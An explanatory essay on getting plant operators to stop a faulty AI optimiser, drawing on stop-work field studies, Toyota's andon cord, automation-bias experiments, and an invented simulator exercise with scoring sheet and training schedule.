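*We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) reports on ten focus groups with workers in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. Weber and colleagues found that stopping depended on procedures, technical conditions and other people as well as an individual's willingness. They concluded that a company has to build an environment that supports the authority to stop. The paper's title sums up the workers' difficulty, which is that the job still has to be done after they stop.

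*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports that workers worried about how others would react and whether anyone would find them credible. Job security and experience also affected their decisions. Written authority to stop helped because workers could point to it as their reason.

Havinga and colleagues wanted to observe stopping directly, because focus groups record only what people say about it. The lead researcher spent three months at a water utility and went out with six repair crews, ten operators in all. The crews fixed burst mains, leaks and faulty valves, often beside traffic.

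Operators often stopped jobs. Those working alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs, and crews stopped at least one job on more than half the days observed. They usually returned the job to the dispatchers with a note of what it needed, such as a bigger crew, different tools or more time than the shift had left. They didn't regard this as a safety decision, and nobody asked them to justify it. New operators learned when to hand over a job as part of learning the trade.

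Safety checklists had much less effect. All but one of the crews said that a checklist they had filled in that day contained items they considered impossible. Some ticked these items, some left them blank and some put a cross, but they did the work in much the same way. They reasoned that any other crew would arrive with the same tools and meet the same conditions, so stopping would have moved the risk to somebody else without reducing it.

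The researcher saw a checklist requirement stop a job only once, when the job turned out to be inside a rail corridor. The rules required a rail observer, and the operator rang the dispatchers to ask for one without opening the checklist. Unlike stopping over an "impossible" item, stopping here would change something, because the next attempt could have an observer.

Crews still felt pressure to keep working. They were more reluctant to stop when customers had no water or when stopping would leave an open hole in the street. They carried on if a job was urgent and no replacement crew was free. Operators at the most remote depot more often heard what had happened to the jobs they handed over, and they talked more about the extra work that handovers caused for colleagues.

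The two studies partly disagree about written authority to stop. The gas workers found it useful, while Havinga and colleagues doubt that it is the best way to get people to stop. Both may be right about their own settings, since a policy supports workers who expect an argument, but the water crews seldom had to argue. Havinga and colleagues also point out that such policies can create a duty to stop and a way to hold the worker responsible for an accident, which may increase the fear of blame that the policy was meant to reduce.

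The water study covers one organisation, and most of the stops were about doing a job efficiently, so it doesn't show that the same crews would stop during a fast-moving emergency. But it does suggest testing any stop control by asking whether the operator has another acceptable way to get the work done.

### A simulated plant that pays for output

An experiment can isolate the effect of money from that of the other pressures. Annette Kluge, a psychologist at Ruhr University Bochum, and her colleagues built a simulated plant that separates solvent from waste water. Volunteers start up the plant repeatedly and earn more for higher output. The safe start-up procedure is slower and produces less than a forbidden shortcut. Volunteers lose pay if an occasional audit finds that they have broken the rule.

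Some volunteers took the shortcut. In different experiments, the researchers varied what people knew about the audits and whether pay was presented as a gain or a loss, to see how this affected rule-breaking. The rates would be a poor forecast for a real plant, because they depend on the sums the experimenters chose.

The incentive is easy to work out. If the shortcut earns an extra g, and an audit catches it with probability q and costs the volunteer f, breaking the rule pays whenever

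g > q × f

In an invented example, a shortcut earns an extra $2 per start-up and carries a $10 penalty if an audit catches it. The shortcut is profitable if audits catch one violation in ten, because the expected penalty is $1, but not if they catch one in four, which raises the expected penalty to $2.50.

A plant that rewards uptime and penalises missed stops gives operators a choice similar to whether to take a shortcut, but with a much smaller chance of being caught. An auditor can find a shortcut in a log, but leaving an optimiser running involves no action to log, so the auditor would have to reconstruct what the operator should have noticed. Removing the reward for uptime is simpler than raising the penalty, which could compensate in theory but would also give operators a stronger reason to hide what happened.

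The game leaves out much of what matters in a plant. Nobody can get hurt, no colleague has to take over and no manager is watching. The game can show that payment affects rule-breaking, but not how that effect compares with the effect of fear or loyalty.

### Is it enough to give everyone authority to stop?

Many companies say that anyone may stop unsafe work, but a person will use that authority only if they recognise the danger, believe that the decision is theirs, can bear the consequences and expect the stop to achieve something.

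At Line 6B, the main failure was in recognising the leak. The operator had the authority to stop and had suspected a leak since the first restart, but more experienced people persuaded him that the line needed more oil. At Richmond, people recognised enough of the danger to recommend a shutdown, but then treated the decision as someone else's to make. The water crews whose checklists included impossible items had no reason to expect that stopping would help.

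Formal authority still has some value, but a company that only issues the policy has dealt with just one of the obstacles.

### Toyota's andon cord

Toyota's assembly lines seem to show that giving workers the authority to stop production is enough for them to use it. Any worker can stop the line by pulling the andon cord, a rope that runs along it (a button in some plants), and workers use the cord constantly.

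But a pull doesn't normally stop the line at once. It first lights a lamp and sounds a chime to call the team leader. The car keeps moving towards the end of the workstation. If the leader and the worker solve the problem before it gets there, the leader cancels the call and the line never stops. If they don't, the line stops automatically at that point.

Suppose a car spends 60 seconds at each station, and a worker finds a cross-threaded bolt after 35 seconds. The leader has 25 seconds to arrive and help. The worker only has to decide whether she needs help, which is much easier than deciding whether a bolt is worth halting the factory.

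A Harvard Business School case by Kazuhiro Mishina (1992) on Toyota's plant in Kentucky reports that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line, so most pulls lost almost no production. Frequent use also makes a pull unremarkable, much as handing over a job was at the water utility.

The cord therefore gives workers authority, brings a quick response and causes little disruption at first. If nobody solves the problem in time, the line stops by default, so the stop doesn't depend on anyone's courage. Enbridge's ten-minute rule had the same logic, but people had to enforce it, and they extended the limit when the explanation seemed good enough. A timer that shut down the pumps would have made the shutdown harder to postpone, although it might also have stopped healthy pipelines.

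A process plant can copy this only in part. A car line is usually safe when it is standing still, and a loose bolt gets no worse in 25 seconds, but a reactor may be heating up while the team leader walks over. Calling for help first therefore makes sense only when a shutdown is expensive and can wait, and the plant should shut down by default if nobody answers. A single press should both disengage an optimiser and call an engineer.

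### How far a cheap disengagement control would help

No study cited here has measured whether operators under production pressure stop an AI optimiser more readily if the plant can keep running without it. The conclusions below are inferences from the accidents and field studies.

A good fallback gives the operator another way to finish the job, as the water crews had. The plant still makes its product, only less efficiently, which should weaken several of the pressures against stopping. A manager has less reason to object to $8,000 in lost savings and checks than to a $600,000 shutdown. An unneeded stop is also less embarrassing when the only visible result is a slightly higher energy bill.

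Making stops less costly to the company would relieve only some of the pressure on operators. If their bonuses depend on the optimiser's uptime, they lose money by disengaging it, however little the stop costs the company. Colleagues may still resent the stop if the fallback means hours of manual work. And if engineers never investigate, the next shift will re-engage the same faulty program, and operators will reasonably conclude that stopping is pointless. Calling an engineer automatically would help only if the engineer comes and has time to fix the cause.

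The pressure also returns if the plant comes to depend on the optimiser, like the data centre with more servers than it could cool under its conventional rules. Managers will then start to ask operators whether they are sure about stopping it, even though the button and the written policy have not changed.

The more serious danger is that operators will disengage the optimiser when they need to carry out an expensive shutdown of the unit. An operator who dreads the argument over a shutdown may disengage the optimiser instead, because nobody will object and it would feel decisive. At Richmond this would have achieved nothing, because the pipe would have kept leaking whichever program chose the setpoints.

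The procedure should therefore state what happens if disengaging doesn't work. For example, if a reactor's temperature is still rising ten minutes after the operator disengages the optimiser, the procedure could require her to shut the reactor down or have an automatic timer do it. Engineers would have to base this delay on how quickly that particular reactor could cause harm. A safety trip must still shut the reactor down sooner if the temperature crosses its limit.

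A company can look for signs of production pressure in its own records. Suppose operators disengage the optimiser four times a week for most of the month but only once in the last week, when their bonus is at stake. If the plant was running under similar conditions throughout, the bonus is probably influencing them. A few months of data would be too little to prove this, but enough to justify removing the bonus to see whether the pattern disappears.

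## How operators should be trained to stop an optimiser

Removing a bonus takes away one reason to leave a faulty optimiser running. The operator still has to notice the fault and know how to run the plant once the optimiser is off. Training can help with both, although nearly all the evidence comes from students at simulated plants.

Stopping an optimiser takes five skills: noticing that it is wrong, deciding what to do while still unsure, operating the control, running the plant on the fallback, and defending the decision afterwards. The first three correspond to monitoring, deciding and intervening in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems. The paper describes an overseer's work but does not test how to teach it. The training experiments below are older and used conventional automation.

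### Noticing that the optimiser is wrong

The simplest training is a warning that the automation can fail, but Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, found that a warning did little by itself. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which ran automatically like a small process plant. When something broke, an automated aid raised the alarm, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. Students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs, but had to click to see each one.

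The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they trained with the aid, and the researchers warned everyone that it might fail. The aid worked perfectly through ten faults for half the students. For the other half it missed two of the ten, and the researchers told those students how well they were detecting faults. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes.

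In this test, the aid first failed to raise an alarm at the tenth fault. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80 per cent did not react in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent. The warned students had learned about as much from one miss as the others had from their training, but in a real plant that first miss might cause an accident.

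The benefit did not extend to a different kind of failure. In the last fault of the test, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues report the opposite pattern in an earlier experiment from their laboratory. Trainees who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly but were no more watchful while the aid was silent. A plant should therefore stage each kind of failure its optimiser can have, including false readings, a frozen program and an unfamiliar feed.

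With only 23 students in the analysis, one person could change a group's result by about 10 percentage points. The students also trained and took the test on the same day, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last a month.

### Deciding while still unsure

Operators can look at the right evidence and still make the wrong decision. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (*Misuse of automation*, 2010) gave 88 engineering students a similar diagnostic aid. After half an hour or two hours of correct diagnoses, it gave a wrong one. About 20 per cent of the students who had never seen the aid fail accepted this wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5 per cent of those who had seen it make one mistake at the start of the session.

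Eleven students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six had not checked everything they needed to. The other five had looked at all the readings that contradicted the aid, but four of them seemed not to have taken in what they saw. So telling operators to check the readings may not be enough. An instructor could ask trainees to say what they expect before they open a display, for example, "If the reactor is really at 83 °C, the second thermometer should agree." This is a suggestion based on the result, and the researchers did not test it.

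Kluge, Nazir and Manca (2014), in *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs*, argue that operators learn from remembered cases, each with a situation, a decision and how well the decision turned out. They recommend that operators practise handling abnormal situations and conflicting goals in simulations, and learn how predictive control and real-time optimisation work. They base these recommendations on learning theory rather than on a trial of such a course.

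Operators see few faults on real shifts. If a harmful fault occurs on one shift in 1,000 and an operator works 220 shifts a year, she will experience one about every four and a half years. An instructor could show her 20 short recordings in an hour, half of them with faults. For each, she would choose whether to carry on, investigate, disengage the optimiser or shut down the plant, and then learn what was happening. The recordings should cover fixed limits, warning signs and behaviour that is hard to explain.

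### Operating the control

Operators need little training to press a stop button, but they may forget what to do next. They have to confirm that the optimiser is off, use the backup switch if the stop has failed, and correct any bad setpoints the optimiser left behind.

Pressure from other people may make these checks harder to remember. In *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019) trained 76 engineering students to start up the simulated waste-water plant described earlier. The procedure had 13 steps, and the students also had to record a tank level every 50 seconds. Two weeks later, just before starting the plant again, some of them had to go through a mock job interview and do mental arithmetic on camera, in front of two unfriendly people in white coats.

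The stress made students worse at recording the tank level, though it did not reduce the plant's output. Among those who had taken a refresher, the stressed students made an average of 2.4 of the three recordings, while the unstressed students made all three. An operator with a manager standing behind her might press the button correctly and then forget to check the setpoints. Drills should therefore continue until she has checked them, and some should include an observer. The students were stressed before the task, so the experiment doesn't show how much a telephone call during it would matter.

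### Running the plant on the fallback

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that an operator who takes over by hand needs more skill than usual, because something is probably wrong with the process, but that automation gives her less practice. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most highly automated aid in the experiment.

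Some manual skills last longer than others. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, but had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. A plant operator may likewise remember how to move a valve but misjudge what will happen next. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) point out that process variables respond slowly and affect one another, so practice on the fallback should last long enough for trainees to see the results of their actions.

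Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, measured how much of a start-up procedure people forget within weeks. They trained 240 engineering students on three versions of the waste-water plant, 80 on each. The students trained for two hours in week 1, and three-quarters of them took a half-hour refresher in week 2. Everyone tried the start-up again in week 3 without help. The table gives the average number of mistakes in the first attempt, as a percentage of the mistakes possible:

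| Start-up procedure | Practice refresher | Test refresher | Rehearsal without the plant | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 26 | 39 | 42 | 53 |
| Later steps depend on a temperature | 35 | 60 | 60 | 67 |
| Two procedures at once | 35 | 48 | 43 | 64 |

The practice group made the fewest mistakes on all three versions, although its lead over the test group was statistically clear only on the second. Part of that lead may reflect the amount of practice, because the practice group started the plant four times with the manual, while the test group started it only once and without the manual.

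Among students who had no refresher, output on the version with two procedures at once fell from 490 litres of purified gas in their best training run to 44 litres in their first attempt in week 3. Comparing a best run with a first attempt exaggerates the decline, but on the same comparison the practice group's output fell only from 435 to 294 litres.

Written refreshers preserve practical skill less well than practice does. Kluge and Frank's *Counteracting skill decay* (2014) reports two experiments with 68 participants each. Practising or demonstrating the start-up preserved the skill. Mental rehearsal and a knowledge test preserved knowledge, but skill still declined moderately. In the experiment involving stress, students who had practised made about 267 litres in their first attempt, while those who had not made 138. The two groups did equally well on a written test. A plant therefore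 can't rely on a written exam to show that an operator can run it by hand.

By the third attempt in that experiment, output no longer differed significantly between students who had the refresher and those who had not. An operator who takes over a hot reactor may not get a third attempt, so plants should assess operators on their first attempt of the day, before any warm-up.

Based on a review of the wider research, Ruhr University Bochum (2022) reports that even minor refreshers have an effect. But these start-up experiments tested students after two weeks, and none followed trainees into a working plant. Kluge and colleagues caution that a laboratory with engineering students differs from a plant with experienced operators.

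### Defending the decision afterwards

None of these experiments tested how to prepare operators for a difficult conversation after a stop. Besides pointing to her written authority, an operator can practise a short statement of what she saw, which rule she followed and how the plant is now:

> "Two thermometer readings differed by 2 °C, and the gap was new. The procedure requires me to disengage at that point. The reactor is stable, and a technician is on the way."

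Supervisors also need to practise responding to a stop. Operators find it easier to stop the optimiser again when their supervisor first asks "What do you need?" rather than how much production they have lost.

### A simulator exercise with a drifting thermometer

This invented exercise lasts 25 minutes and covers all five skills. An optimiser controls a reactor by setting the temperature of its coolant, which starts at 30 °C. The optimiser relies on reactor thermometer A. Thermometer B is independent, and the safety trip has its own sensor and activates at 95 °C. The procedure requires the operator to disengage the optimiser if a new gap between A and B reaches 2 °C, or if either thermometer reads 87 °C.

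From minute 4, thermometer A reads too low, and the error grows by 0.25 °C every minute. The optimiser warms the coolant to keep A's reading at 83 °C, so the reactor gets hotter. One instructor plays the production manager and another plays the field operator, who works outside among the equipment. The trainee must also log a tank level every five minutes.

| Minute | What happens | What the trainee should do |
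|---|---|---|
| 0 | The shift is six tonnes behind target and a tanker is waiting. A and B both read 83.0 °C. | Check both thermometers and which controller is in charge. |
| 4 | A starts to drift. | Nothing yet, because the gap is too small to see. |
| 8 | A reads 83.0 °C and B reads 84.0 °C. | Check that the gap is new, and ask the field operator to read the gauge on the reactor. |
| 10 | B reads 84.5 °C. The manager telephones: "Can the optimiser stay on until the tanker is full?" | Explain that the thermometers disagree and that she will disengage if the gap reaches 2 °C. End the call within a minute. |
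| 11 | The field operator reports 84.8 °C. | Conclude that A is wrong and disengage the optimiser. |
| 12 | B reads 85.0 °C, if the optimiser is still on. | Disengage at once, because the gap has reached 2 °C. |
| Up to 2 minutes after the stop | The screen shows that the optimiser is off but the coolant is still at its last setting, about 32 °C. | Confirm the stop, enter the procedure's safe coolant setting of 28 °C and call a technician. |
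| 15 | The manager asks her to switch the optimiser back on. | Refuse until the technician has repaired A and the supervisor has approved the restart. |
| 16–25 | The reactor cools towards 83 °C. | Adjust the coolant by hand using B, and log the reason for the stop. |

If the trainee doesn't disengage the optimiser, B reaches 87 °C at minute 20. The instructor ends the run a minute later and records a missed stop.

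Trainees should also do a harmless version of the exercise, without being told which version they have. It begins the same way, including the manager's first call, so that trainees don't learn to treat the call as a sign of a fault. The optimiser again warms the coolant, but this time correctly, because the incoming feed has become colder. Thermometers A and B agree, and the display shows the feed temperature. The trainee should notice that the colder feed explains the warming and leave the optimiser running.

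The scoring sheet penalises mistakes in both versions:

| Mistake | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Missed stop: the optimiser is still on at minute 21 | 10 |
| Late stop: after minute 13 but before minute 21 | 4 |
| Leaving the warm coolant setting in place for more than two minutes after the stop | 4 |
| Failing to confirm that the optimiser is off | 2 |
| Using thermometer A to run the reactor by hand | 3 |
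| Restarting the optimiser because the manager asked | 10 |
| Unneeded stop without looking for an explanation | 5 |
| Unneeded stop after checking the thermometers and feed | 2 |
| Shutting down the reactor when disengaging would have been enough | 6 |

Over ten faulty runs and ten harmless ones, a trainee who always disengages the optimiser without looking for an explanation loses 50 points for unneeded stops, and one who never disengages it loses 100. A trainee who misses one fault and makes two unneeded stops without looking for an explanation loses 20.

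These weights are a matter of judgement. Basing them on the earlier financial figures would make a missed stop count about 200 times as much as an unneeded one, and trainees would have little reason to look for explanations. The company should use the scores only for training, because cutting someone's bonus over a good-faith stop would break its promise to accept such stops.

In the debrief, the trainee should explain what she saw and when she first had doubts before the instructor reveals the fault, so that hindsight has less influence on her account. The instructor then replays the readings from the two thermometers and compares the time of her first doubt with the time she pressed the button. If she had doubts at minute 9 but waited until minute 15, they should discuss whether she needed more information or was reacting to the telephone call.

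Next they replay the call, and the trainee tries a shorter answer. They check whether she corrected the coolant setting, then she repeats the exercise with a different sensor fault. If several trainees overlook the difference between the thermometer readings, engineers should change the display or add an alarm.

### A training programme

Kluge recommends staged training followed by refreshers for unusual control-room situations (Kluge (2016), in *Cognitive Readiness*). The programme below applies that approach to an optimiser:

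| Part | Proposed schedule | Support from experiments | Matters of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | Three days: manual operation and the fallback first, then the optimiser with staged failures and harmless surprises | Experiencing failures improved checking and detection in students | The length, the order and the harmless surprises |
| Live disengagement drills | Once a month on each crew, on a quiet shift with every trip armed | None tested a live disengagement | The whole drill |
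| Periods on the fallback | One day a month, rotating among crews | Repeated practice preserved a simulated start-up | How often, and how well the practice transfers |
| Refreshers | Two to four weeks after initial training, then every three months | A half-hour refresher helped over two weeks | Every interval longer than that |
| Joint sessions | Twice a year, with supervisors and production managers | None tested joint sessions | The whole session, although the accidents described earlier give reasons for it |

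If a plant runs on its fallback for one day a month and has five crews working 12-hour shifts, each crew practises only about once every two and a half months, because the day has two shifts. A plant that uses the same weekday every month should also check that the same crew isn't always on duty.

The three-month refresher interval is a starting point. The plant could halve it for an operator who fails her first attempt, or extend it to four or five months for one who passes two in a row. Operators should do the exercise by hand, with a manual available during practice but not during the assessment.

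Live drills should use the real button and continue until the crew has checked the setpoints. The monthly test of the control can serve as the drill, as long as a different operator presses the button each time.

Kluge, Nazir and Manca note that conventional training simulators leave out coordination between the control room and field operators. A real field operator should therefore sometimes take part and report gauge readings by radio. In joint sessions, a production manager could sit at the panel while an operator telephones to ask about a tanker. The manager would then experience how hard it is to diagnose a fault while answering such calls.

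Twelve ten-minute drills, four two-hour refreshers and two two-hour joint sessions take 14 hours a year, which is less than 1 per cent of 1,800 working hours. The fallback shifts are additional, but the plant keeps producing during them.

### When incentives or design are at fault

Training may seem unlikely to help much if the company pays operators to keep the optimiser on or hides the warning signs across several screens. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, supports this objection. It concludes that experts as well as beginners tend to rely too much on automated advice, and that this tendency "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

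Manzey also helped run the experiments in which training reduced errors. The findings are compatible because the training reduced errors without eliminating them and gave little protection against a kind of failure that trainees had not experienced.

Other influences lie outside the operator's control. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites an argument that effective overseers need four things: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. Training can improve an operator's knowledge and perhaps her self-control. But her power to act depends on a working stop button, and a bonus for uptime can give her the wrong intentions.

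In a hypothetical example, operators notice half of all harmful faults but, because of a bonus, act on only 40 per cent of those they notice. They therefore stop the optimiser in 20 per cent of the cases where they should. Training them to notice 80 per cent of harmful faults would raise this to 32 per cent. Removing the bonus instead, so that they act on 90 per cent of the faults they notice, would raise it to 45 per cent. Doing both would raise it to 72 per cent.

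The objection is therefore right that training can't replace better incentives, but operators would still miss half the faults if the company removed the bonus. A company should fix known problems with pay and displays first, because training people to work around them wastes effort.

### Whether drills teach operators to distrust a good system

If an optimiser fails in every training session, operators may start to expect failures on every shift. The experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues gives some support to this concern, because trust in the diagnostic aid fell sharply after its first wrong diagnosis and recovered only partly over the next ten or so correct ones.

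The students' lower trust seems to have been useful. While the aid worked correctly, those who had seen it fail checked 97 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 92 per cent for the others, without taking significantly longer. They were also less likely to accept the wrong diagnosis later. But Bahner and colleagues did not measure how often the students rejected correct diagnoses, so their experiment can't show whether training also caused unnecessary interventions.

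Practising the fallback may also lead operators to disengage the optimiser more often, because they become better at running the plant manually. *Understanding Is Key*, a paper on trust in a real automated system, cites research showing that operators are more likely to work by hand when they trust their own abilities more than the automation.

Training should give operators an accurate level of trust in the optimiser. *Vertrauen in KI kalibrieren* (2025), a German article co-written by Kluge on calibrating trust in AI, explains that trust depends both on how trustworthy a system is and on how its users perceive it. Instructors should tell trainees how often the optimiser fails in practice, since an exercise with faults in half the runs gives a very different impression. Instructors who stage a fault on the live plant should tell the crew afterwards that they caused it.

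The company can then check whether unneeded stops have become too frequent. Suppose, as before, that a harmful fault occurs on one shift in 1,000, a timely stop saves $1.6 million on average, and a disengagement costs $8,000. A plant with 90 shifts a month can expect 0.09 harmful faults a month. If training raises the share of these faults that operators stop in time by 30 percentage points, it saves 0.09 × 0.3 × $1.6 million, or about $43,000 a month. That would cover five extra unneeded stops a month, before counting the cost of the training. If the plant gets 20 extra stops instead, instructors should add more harmless surprises to the exercises, and engineers should find out which of the optimiser's actions the operators can't explain.
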